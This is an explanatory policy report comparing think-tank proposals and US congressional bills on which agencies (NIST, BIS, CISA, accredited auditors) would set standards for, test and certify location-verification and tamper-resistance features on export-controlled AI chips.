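# Who would certify governance features on AI chips? Proposals for NIST, the US export-control bureau and allied agencies

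## What would be certified, and what does certification involve?

AI developers train and run their largest models on specialised chips in data centres, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful of these chips. Since 2023, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed that the chips carry features to help enforce the restrictions, such as a function that reports the chip's location or one that shuts it down when a digital permit expires. These functions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They may sit in the chip, in its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) or in the server around it, and they differ from ordinary security features because they serve a policy aim. A government that meant to rely on one would want someone other than the manufacturer to confirm that it works. Certification provides that confirmation through a formal statement,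 by an independent body, that the product meets a stated requirement.

### Which chips, and why smuggling matters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls and decides on licence applications. Its control list classifies high-end data-centre chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. Sending these products to China has required a licence since October 2022, and the list of destinations has grown. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, the list includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still buy there without a licence if the seller files reports.

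The same rule covers chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, counted across linked data centres.

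Once a chip has left the country, though, BIS has no reliable way to know who holds it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how easily smugglers can exploit this. Exporters check buyers against a government blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler founded a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

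Nobody has a firm count of smuggled chips. The Center for AI Safety, on a page that campaigns for tighter controls, estimates that 140,000 were smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion indisputable but its exact volume unknown. That same month C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes still in use, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. US authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to a Reuters story that Crouse (2025) summarised in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*.

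Hidden trackers suit a handful of suspicious shipments, but a feature built into the chip could in principle cover every shipment. BIS raised this idea in October 2023, when it asked the public for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large AI models. According to CNAS, BIS added that chips with such features could then fall outside the control numbers altogether. Congress took up a compulsory version in 2025 with the Chip Security Act, which CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* summarises as requiring "chip security mechanisms" before export.

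### What the features do

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. CSET favours timing the chip's signed replies to trusted servers, which puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from them. GPS is less reliable for this because its signals can be forged and often fail to get through data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

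Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the firmware or software it runs. The chip holds a private cryptographic key that never leaves it, and the checker receives the matching public key in advance. During a check, a protected part of the chip measures the firmware and signs the measurement with the private key. The checker then uses the public key to confirm that the measurement came from that chip. Google already checks the chips in its own data centres in a similar way, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the technique to claims about what the chip has been doing, such as how much computation went into training a model.

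Neither location checks nor statements about firmware identify who is using a chip, a gap that the November 2026 rule makes important. For example, a chip that is lawfully in Malaysia passes every location check even while a Chinese company rents it over the internet.

An operating licence goes further and controls whether the chip works at all. It is a small signed file that unlocks the chip for a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts something that tracks use, for example clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new file. O'Gara and colleagues go through the obvious frauds and a remedy for each:

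- An owner might forge a licence, so the issuer signs every one and the chip checks the signature.
- An owner might use an old licence twice, so licences carry a number that only goes up, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last.
- An owner might copy one licence to many chips, so each names the single device it unlocks.

Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its products. These licences are unrelated to export licences, which are the government's permission to ship goods.

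Other designs limit how many chips can work together at high speed. The manufacturer might build a fixed group of chips into one unit with very little bandwidth to the outside, or give each chip a cap on its connections that only a regulator could raise. Both are meant to let a buyer run ordinary workloads while making it hard to assemble the huge clusters that train the most advanced models.

All of these designs fail if the owner can read the private key or bypass the meter, so the proposals also cover the physical housing. O'Gara and colleagues call a housing tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice interference, even though the housing doesn't prevent it. A tamper-resistant housing makes interference too expensive for some attackers, though not for every attacker who matters. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could afford to defeat.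 A housing may also react to interference, for instance by deleting its keys.

CNAS regards tamper-evidence as a relatively feasible next step, sufficient where someone can inspect the hardware periodically. A certifier would have to require tamper-evident housing. A certificate for the location function alone would be worth little, since someone with a copied key could defeat the function without altering it.

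### One chip, five jobs

Suppose an American company designs a data-centre chip, the K1, and wants to sell 5,000 of them to an operator in Malaysia. The K1 answers location checks and has a tamper-evident housing, and the company hopes these features will make the sale easier. For that to happen, somebody has to write a requirement, test the K1 against it, vouch for the tester, issue a certificate and decide what weight to give the certificate. In much of the debate, "certify" covers all five jobs, although they require different skills and, in some cases, different legal powers.

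A tester could not measure compliance with a requirement like "The K1 shall report its location securely." A usable requirement would specify the maximum location error, how often the chip must respond, and what happens if it stops responding. It would also have to define "tamper-proof" by describing the attacker, including the attacker's budget, because the same housing might be tamper-proof against a dealer with a workshop but only tamper-resistant against an intelligence service.

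The natural candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards and measurement agency within the Commerce Department. NIST helps industry develop voluntary standards, which bind a company only when a law, a contract or another agency's rule requires it to follow them. BIS could make a NIST standard binding by citing it in an export rule, or it could put technical requirements directly into a rule. BIS does not always draft its own rules. Its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

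**Testing the product.** A tester would take samples of the K1 and try to extract the private key, load altered firmware, or open the housing and close it again without leaving a trace. A private hardware-security laboratory could do this, preferably with the designer's help. O'Gara and colleagues warn that testing existing protections on AI chips may be difficult unless the chips' designers cooperate.

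A government alternative that comes up often is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of NIST that evaluates AI systems and serves as industry's main point of contact for such testing. Its official name changed because a presidential order of September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of what American and foreign models can do in areas such as cyberattack and biology. The list does not include chips, so attacking the K1 with a probe station would be new work for CAISI.

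The K1's maker may well choose and pay the testing laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. An accreditor examines the laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and independence, rather than the chip itself. NIST already accredits laboratories through a programme called NVLAP, which is listed among the agency's services on its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated the day after the September order). Accreditation for one kind of test does not carry over to another, so NVLAP would need a scheme for this work.

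**Issuing the certificate.** A laboratory report records what the testers tried and what happened. Somebody must then judge whether the results meet the requirement and sign the certificate. NIST could do this, as could a private certification company or an agency of an allied government. The certificate would have to identify the exact hardware and firmware it covers, which is difficult because CNAS wants chips that force their owners to install security updates. Either the certificate must remain valid after an update, or somebody must check each new version quickly enough that the certificate does not lapse.

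**Deciding how the certificate affects export licensing.** The certificate can affect the sale to Malaysia only at this last step, where BIS makes the decision. The bureau could grant the export licence more readily, allow a larger quantity or reduce the reporting that comes with the sale. It has eased licensing in exchange for conditions before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided exporters meet a list of conditions. One condition caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what US customers receive. Another requires the recipient to screen its own customers so that unauthorised users can't reach the chips remotely. BIS could add a certified location feature to a list of that kind. It could also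 decline to, in which case the certificate would have no effect on the K1's exports.

Even careful writers use "certify" and related words to mean different things. CSET recommends that a "BIS-certified" third party run the servers that carry out location checks. That is closer to accreditation, since BIS would be vouching for an organisation's fitness rather than for any chip. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter "certifies" that it meets the conditions, which is a declaration by an interested party. Engineers use "certificate" for a piece of signed data that a chip produces by itself.

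### When the owner is the attacker

Security certification is normally meant to protect the product's owner. A bank that buys a certified encryption device wants assurance that thieves cannot extract its keys. The bank and the certifier both want the device to be secure, so the bank has good reason to report any flaw it finds.

The K1's buyer may want the opposite. O'Gara and colleagues observe that work on chip security has largely aimed to protect users' secrets, whereas a chip that monitors compliance needs protection from "the users themselves". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly says that the people with the strongest motive to send false location reports are the ones who have the chips.

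In the simplest fraud a tester has to consider, the Malaysian operator opens one K1, reads out its private key and loads the key onto another device that can run the same protocol. That device stays in the Malaysian data centre and answers every location check on time, while the K1 goes to China. The operator can work on the chip in private for months, and with 5,000 copies it can ruin a few. The electron microscopes that reveal a chip's internal structure are also getting cheaper. An operator that finds a way in will tell no one, so BIS might go on honouring the certificate long after it stopped being true.

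The level of protection needed depends on the buyer. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend a good deal but still fear getting caught. In an openly adversarial one, they spend very large sums and do not care about being discovered. A well-known cloud company that could lose its licence probably belongs in the first group, and a front company in the second. A military laboratory that already has smuggled chips belongs in the third, where tamper-evidence achieves almost nothing because no inspector will see the evidence. If a certificate did not name the setting, BIS might rely on it in the wrong one.

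Some consumer devices are already built to resist their owners. Apple's iPhones block unauthorised applications even when the owner wants them, and many video games rely on a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. These are weaker precedents for certifying that a device can resist a state. CNAS says that commercial versions of the technology are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues add that much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat.

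Honest buyers would also need the certificate to assure them that the governance features are reliable and secure. A housing that wrongly detects tampering could interrupt a training run across thousands of chips, and outsiders who learned to control a licensing function could switch off a data centre. Buyers will also want to know what the chip reveals about the work it does. American buyers turned down government-designed hardware on such grounds in the 1990s. The National Security Agency had developed the Clipper chip, which gave US agencies a built-in way to listen to voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. Objections over privacy and weaknesses in the design kept it from wide use.

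## Which bodies do think tanks want to do the work?

Several of the proposals respond to a request that the Bureau of Industry and Security made in October 2023, in a rule tightening its controls on AI chips. The bureau asked for technical ways to limit the training of large AI models. It did not mention location checks, which dominate the later proposals.

BIS sketched an example in which a manufacturer would sell a fixed set of up to 256 AI chips. The chips would exchange data quickly with each other, but the set could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second when communicating with anything outside it. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in a "tamperproof" part of the silicon. BIS asked how long such products would take to reach the market, what they would cost, whether anyone would buy them and how to make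 them hard to circumvent. It did not ask who would check the products, or say what kind of attacker the key storage would have to withstand.

BIS took comments until 17 January 2024, after an extension announced in the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, submitted *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), which urged the bureau to consider requiring secure enclaves on advanced chips. An enclave is a part of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Chaudhry and Klein consider enclaves more robust than the simpler security modules that AI chips already carry. They also wanted BIS to support chipmakers and outside experts in auditing, testing and improving these protections.

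They describe a demonstration that the institute built with a start-up called Mithril Security. The owner of an AI model lends it to a borrower, who runs it on their own computers. The enclave hides the model from the borrower, reports how much computing the borrower does, and lets the owner switch the model off. The demonstration ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, and the two authors concede that its speed and some known hardware attacks are obstacles to real use.

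Chaudhry and Klein's comment therefore includes a rule-maker (BIS) and some testers, but nobody who decides whether a chip has passed. They also imagine large clusters that need permission from "an authority" before a big training run, but don't say which authority. They are more specific about who should help shape the rules. BIS takes advice from standing technical committees, and they asked it to include civil society groups as well.

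RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published its answer on 18 January 2024, a day after the comment period closed. The subtitle of *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, repeats the heading of BIS's question. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes a study of threats: which export-control aims the mechanisms could serve, who might attack them and how, and what protections could help. It doesn't assign work to any agency, but a certifier would need this kind of analysis first.

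### NIST for the standards, Commerce for the reward

Think tanks were left to propose how agencies should divide the work. CNAS did so first, in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which appeared while BIS was still taking comments. It proposed that the White House issue an executive order creating a NIST-led working group to get governance mechanisms into every export-controlled data-centre chip. The departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies would lend staff and expertise. A panel from industry and universities would give technical advice. NIST would also write technical standards and publish reference implementations, which are working designs that a chipmaker can copy or adapt.

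CNAS says it wants a working group because the mechanisms need long collaboration between government and industry, and because an executive order could speed things up. It says little about why it chose NIST, beyond that the agency would be suitable. CNAS may have chosen NIST because the agency already writes security standards for hardware, and because a company may speak more freely about the weaknesses of its chips to an agency that cannot refuse it an export licence.

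However, NIST would not control the most important part of the requirement. CNAS asks the Commerce Department to define the features a chip needs for a given market, after studying the likely attackers with Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. For instance, NIST might describe four grades of protective housing, and Commerce would decide which is good enough for Malaysia. Some division like this is probably unavoidable, since much of what the government knows about foreign intelligence services' skill with chips must be secret.

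CNAS proposed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, handle testing. CISA would run red teams, which attack a product to find its flaws, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for flaws they report. CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of AI chips already on sale. Hostile owners keep quiet about any flaw they find, and a prize is a sensible answer to that problem because it gives other people a reason to look for the same flaw and report it.

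Red teams and bounties produce a list of flaws, but someone must still decide when the list is short enough, and CNAS doesn't say who. In practice, whichever Commerce official handles the licence application would decide.

CNAS describes the reward in more detail. It borrows the idea of an advance market commitment, a contract in which a government guarantees a market for a product that doesn't exist yet, such as a new vaccine. Chip companies would need such an assurance because the engineering could take 18 months or more. Commerce could provide it without spending public money by promising access to markets that its own rules would otherwise close. Licensing for each destination would then depend on the chip's security features, and Commerce might even relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China.

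Eleven months later, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* proposed a different reward, protecting chips with the right features from new restrictions. For example, a chip with secure location verification would keep its presumption of approval for export to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam, while a chip without it would face a presumption of denial. This is easier to defend politically, since nobody can accuse Commerce of opening a market. But it gives chipmakers no reason to add the features unless they believe tighter controls are coming.

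In January, CNAS had asked NIST to create standards. In its December paper, it instead asked the agency to collect existing ones, identify where they fall short for governance features, and fill the gaps with industry and with bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The starting points include FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and two projects of the Open Compute Project, a consortium that includes almost every large chip and computing company. CNAS reasons that regulators could cite a common reference point, which would also lead chipmakers towards similar features.

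The objection to this route is that the regulated companies would help write the requirement. They know the technology best, so leaving them out would be foolish. But a committee of chipmakers could easily settle on a standard that suits their ordinary customers and does little against a hostile owner. NIST would have to make sure the committee keeps considering that threat.

The proposals for testing are largely unchanged. CNAS suggests that CISA explore red teams and bug bounties, and says British research funders could help find vulnerabilities, but it still does not propose a certifier.

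### BIS as the certifier

Tao Burga, who had co-written CNAS's December paper, named BIS as the certifier in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga 2025), a proposal for the Institute for Progress, another think tank. BIS and its partner agencies would grant a "High Security" certification to chip models whose makers could show that the chips resist smuggling or misuse.

The certificate's value would come from a licence exception, which lets exporters ship without a licence within certain limits. At the time, one such exception allowed each company in many countries to receive the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million. Burga would cut the limit to 200 in less trusted countries and in places he suspects are diversion hotspots, including Malaysia, Singapore and India. Certified chips would keep the limit of 1,700.

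Such a certificate would help with only part of the sale of 5,000 K1s to a Malaysian operator. If a K1 is about as powerful as an H100, the operator could receive 1,700 in a year under the exception, and the maker would need an ordinary licence for the rest.

Burga drafted the text of the rule. A chip could qualify if its exporter and BIS could easily verify, say every month, that it had not gone to a forbidden destination. It could also qualify if its performance would drop sharply after such a move, for instance because somebody revoked its operating licence. Location checks would count from 60 days after publication and performance limits from ten months after. Both kinds of feature would have to resist or reveal tampering, and defeating them would have to be slow or expensive. Burga gives the example of an attack whose time or expense grows with the number of chips.

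A tester who reported only how hard it was to break the first sample would miss how much work each additional chip takes. If an attack took two weeks per chip, it would seriously hinder someone with 5,000 chips to divert. If it took two years of research but then worked on any K1 in an afternoon, the protection would no longer be an obstacle once the research was done.

Burga proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approve each chip model once, with the approval covering every identical chip. Exporters of certified chips would have to tell BIS at once if they learned of successful tampering, and BIS could revoke the certificate. The proposal responds to a procedure in BIS's October 2023 rule, under which exporters notify the bureau before shipping certain chips. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, and Burga reports that handling them shipment by shipment proved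 cumbersome for everyone.

Much of the design works around BIS's limits. Burga calls the bureau chronically underfunded and understaffed, and he doubts that it could test chips in-house. He therefore puts the burden of proof on the chipmaker, which could hire independent evaluators, run a bug bounty, show that it meets existing standards, or release the feature gradually and report what happens. The Defense Department and NIST would help BIS with the technical side. BIS would set goals and use its discretion instead of having to write a detailed specification, which is hard to do for technology still in development.

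If officials have discretion but can't test a chip themselves, they must still judge whether somebody else tested it properly, which takes much of the same expertise. Discretion also weakens companies' incentive to build the features. CNAS wanted Commerce to name the features in advance so that companies would know what to build. Under Burga's scheme, a chipmaker could spend two years on a housing and then learn that BIS wanted a better one.

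Burga's main defence of the scheme is that it can do little harm, because even if certified chips turn out to be easy to defeat, buyers will still receive no more chips than the existing limit allowed. The limit does cap the number of chips, but the scheme could still do harm by diverting BIS's attention. Burga expects the bureau to concentrate on chips that stop responding, "while not worrying about" those that keep reporting a consistent location. A smuggler who could forge the reports would then face less scrutiny than before the certificate existed. Burga replies that forging reports for thousands of chips may be feasible only for openly hostile, state-backed groups, which may be right but is what the certificate is supposed to establish.

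The lower limit for uncertified chips is also easier to evade than it looks, because shell companies are cheap to set up. Nine of them could order 1,800 uncertified chips a year, worth about $45 million. The added cost of using nine companies instead of one is trivial, though nine leave more traces for investigators.

Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 rule in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major US cloud companies now offer services that comply. More recently, BIS made a special authorisation for trusted foreign buyers depend on whether they could show that chips had stayed in the destination country, and it mentioned ping-based checks as one way to do so. These cases show that BIS can tie export treatment to a technical condition. By Burga's account, BIS did not examine and certify a product in either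 case, so certification would be new.

The draft text is out of date because the licence exception was part of the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which the Trump administration was already working to replace in May 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Another rule could still set a higher limit for certified chips.

Burga opposes letting certified chips go to China or Russia because a determined state might get around any mechanism. He disagrees here with CNAS's suggestion about lower-risk Chinese customers. He also opposes making every governance feature mandatory at once. He thinks a mandate would be reasonable for ping-based location checks, which rely on functions that advanced chips already have. Other features still need years of research, and a mandate could force companies to install them before they work.

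### Approving the people who check

Researchers at IAPS and CSET have taken another approach. They would have BIS accredit the organisations that keep track of exported chips.

Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes requiring importers of certain goods, including AI chips, to hire private, for-profit auditors. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their plans, and could penalise any auditor that failed to carry out its plan. BIS could make the audits a condition of a licence, or reward them by letting audited exports go ahead without one. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, says that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking, and notes that no system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

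Their reason is BIS's lack of staff and money. According to Grunewald, the bureau has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks on end users a year. Avellar thinks that even the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for 2027 would not fully close the gap. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS did not consistently check on shipments to China after they arrived, according to a summary in Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026).

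An auditor would visit data centres at random, check that each has the expected number of servers, and inspect a few of them closely. Random repeat visits might have caught the smuggler in Malaysia who moved 2,400 chips to China after the inspectors left.

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a given chip's diversion within six months, assuming inspectors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. For the 5,000 K1s in Malaysia, that scales down to about four visits and $12,500 a year. The implied cost of roughly $3,000 per visit seems low for someone who has to travel to a data centre, count the servers and open some of them. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, audits would add only 0.05% to the price of the chips.

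BIS would not have to decide what sort of company does this work. Grunewald mentions the Big Four accounting firms, inspection and certification companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, manufacturers, and start-ups. He guesses, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and six to 14 people to run it.

The weak point is that the importer, who may be the smuggler, hires and pays the auditor. Auditors who compete for such clients have a reason to be lenient, and a penalty for failing to follow the plan will not apply to an auditor who follows it without probing much. BIS could assign auditors itself, which would remove much of the problem but also some of the competition that Grunewald hopes will lower costs.

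Auditors could investigate who uses the chips and for what, which no certified location feature can do. Avellar suggests searching company records for hidden owners and comparing the customer's stated purpose with its actual line of business.

However, auditors would not vouch for the chip's design. An accountant can confirm that 5,000 K1s are in a hall in Malaysia without knowing whether someone could extract a K1's private key. This becomes a problem once auditors save money by checking remotely instead of in person. Avellar suggests using ping-based checks first, with visits when something looks wrong. The auditor would then rely on the chip's signed replies, and BIS's accreditation of the auditor would be no evidence that those replies are genuine.

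CSET's plan centres on ping-based checks, and its main concern is who runs them. It wants a BIS-certified third party to run the servers, because a chip company that ran its own checks would have a conflict of interest when it had to report its own customers.

CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. If each were responsible only for its own sale, a chip could go missing between two of them without anyone having to report it.

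Even an independent operator would still depend on the K1's maker for the public keys that identify genuine chips. It would also hold a list of where the world's most powerful chips are, which foreign intelligence services would be eager to steal. Leaving the servers with the chip designers would at least mean fewer targets. CSET evidently considers the designers' conflict of interest more dangerous, which seems the better judgment given how much money chip companies make from exports.

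Each responsible company would first choose its own method. After a trial period, BIS could mandate the most suitable one or leave the choice open. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, discussed this trial period with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. He would have BIS accept any method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, but he thinks that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently qualify, which would limit companies to those two options for now. Somebody would also have to decide whether a particular company's system is "secure", so BIS would face the same testing problem that Burga tried to hand to the chipmakers.

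### Does anyone want NIST to certify?

The table shows which body each proposal would assign to each job. A dash means the proposal assigns that job to nobody. Where a proposal has no certificate, the last column shows what the features or audits would earn by themselves.

| Proposal | Date | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who certifies | What the certificate earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
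| Bureau of Industry and Security, request for comment | October 2023 | — | — | — | Exemption from 3A090 and 4A090 |
| CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips* | January 2024 | NIST; Commerce chooses the features for each market | CISA | — | Licences for more destinations |
| Chaudhry and Klein | February 2024 | BIS, by requiring secure enclaves | Chipmakers and outside experts | — | — |
| CNAS, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* | December 2024 | NIST with industry, IEEE and ISO; Commerce chooses the features | CISA | — | Protection from new restrictions |
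| Burga | 2025 | BIS, in the form of general goals | Chipmakers or evaluators they hire | BIS and partner agencies | A yearly limit of 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer instead of 200 |
| Avellar and Grunewald | 2026 | BIS, by approving audit plans | Private auditors, who inspect sites | — (BIS accredits the auditors) | Export without a licence, or with audits as a licence condition |
| CSET | September 2026 | BIS | Companies, during a trial period | — (BIS approves the server operator) | — |

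None of these proposals makes NIST the certifier. The CNAS proposal comes closest, because NIST would lead the working group and write the standards, but Commerce would still judge the value of a chip's features. Only Burga's proposal includes a certificate for the chip itself, and NIST's role in it is advisory.

IAPS and CSET both look to BIS for accreditation, which is a little odd because NIST already has a programme for accrediting laboratories and BIS would have to build one. Data-centre audits do differ from laboratory tests, and BIS can penalise careless auditors, but the proposals could have split the work, with NIST judging competence and BIS punishing misconduct.

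The leaning towards BIS is also weaker evidence than the number of think tanks suggests, because several of the writers work together or comment on each other's drafts. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the auditor proposal and CNAS's first report, which CNAS produced with IAPS. Burga worked on CNAS's second paper, whose acknowledgements thank Aarne, Grunewald and RAND's Kulp for feedback. CSET's three authors are not among these people.

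There is still a good practical case for BIS. Burga points out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau attach conditions to export licences. A NIST certificate would not give a chipmaker access to any market until BIS decided to accept it, so a chipmaker might prefer to deal with BIS from the start.

The case against having BIS certify chips is that it also licenses their export, so its certificate would mix an engineering judgement with a political one. If BIS rejected the K1, its maker might never learn whether testers had opened the housing without leaving a trace or officials had changed their minds about Malaysia. Worse, an administration that wanted a sale to go through could certify a weak chip, and no separate finding would contradict it.

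Burga's scheme allows a partial remedy, because chipmakers may submit independent evaluations and evidence that they meet existing standards. If NIST wrote a standard for governance features and accredited laboratories to test chips against it, BIS could still overrule a laboratory's result, but it would have the laboratory's report when it decided.

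## What would the bills in Congress require, and of whom?

The think tanks' schemes depend on the Commerce Department choosing to adopt them. The *Chip Security Act* (2025) would remove part of that choice by ordering the department to require some kind of check on every controlled AI chip that goes abroad. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced a House version (2025) with seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats.

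The operative sections of both bills concern conditions on exports, all of which the Commerce Secretary would set. The bills' official purpose is to require the Secretary "to issue standards" for chip security mechanisms, which sounds like work for NIST, but the word "standards" appears nowhere else in either text.

The Act is not yet law. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times, giving Commerce more time, widening the range of acceptable mechanisms and adding departments for Commerce to consult.

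### Thirteen months of redrafting

The May 2025 bills were the most demanding. Commerce would have had 180 days to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before it left the United States or changed hands abroad. Export licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

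A second stage would have gone beyond location. Within a year, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to study protection against tampering, "workload verification methods" (ways to check what a chip is computing) and ways to change how a smuggled chip functions. If the Secretary found any of these appropriate, Commerce would have had two more years to require them. Cotton's bill had the Secretary coordinate the study with the Secretary of Defense, while Huizenga's was otherwise almost the same but gave Defense no role in it.

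A replacement text, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), followed on 15 July 2025 (ANS stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute"). It extended the 180 days to a year. Under the May bills, Commerce would require chips to be "outfitted with" mechanisms, but under the July draft they only had to be "secured by" them. The new wording might cover measures that aren't built into the chip, and the draft listed on-site audits as an acceptable mechanism, along with periodic certifications by American companies that all their chips were accounted for.

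The July draft also introduced two limits that remain in later versions. Nothing in the Act would direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside an approved area. The Act also would not direct Commerce to require hardware-based location verification.

In August 2025 Huizenga tried to attach a similar text to that year's defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) no longer listed workload verification or changes to smuggled chips among the methods Commerce had to study. The text was unfinished. Next to the power to keep a record of exported chips, the drafters had left a question in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The amendment would also have given Commerce two years to complete its study of possible improvements but only one year to report the results to Congress.

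The attempt failed, and the Act was still in committee the following spring. The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) noted that the final law left out another AI chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China. The White House had reportedly opposed it after protests from Nvidia.

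The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0, according to the action record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Neither account suggests serious opposition on the committee.

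Supporters described the bill as a technical measure. *Action Alert* (2026), published by the advocacy group FDD Action the day before the vote, said chip manufacturers would have to adopt "technical security measures". In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar said the bill would implement location verification.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, described the requirement more broadly in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expected BIS to require exporters to adopt security mechanisms that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, so a company might be able to comply without any technical measure. CBO's estimate included extra staff only at BIS, which suggests that the committee gave NIST no new duties.

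Huizenga offered another version on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares it with the 2025 texts.

| Version | Deadline for the main requirement | What the mechanism must establish | Whom Commerce must involve | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, May 2025 | 180 days | Where the chip is | Defense, for the later studies | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate |
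| Huizenga, May 2025 | 180 days | Where the chip is | Nobody | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate |
| Drafts of July and August 2025 | One year | Where the chip is | The public, and any agencies Commerce chooses | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate |
| Huizenga, June 2026 | One year | Whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern" | State, Defense, Energy, other relevant agencies and the public | Optional |

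None of these texts mentions NIST, and none creates a certifier.

### The timetable in the June 2026 text

All the deadlines in Huizenga's amendment run from the day the law takes effect. If the President signed it on 20 December 2026, for example, they would fall as follows:

- **18 July 2027 (210 days).** Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose, with a roadmap for introducing them.
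- **16 September 2027 (270 days).** Commerce publishes a proposed rule.
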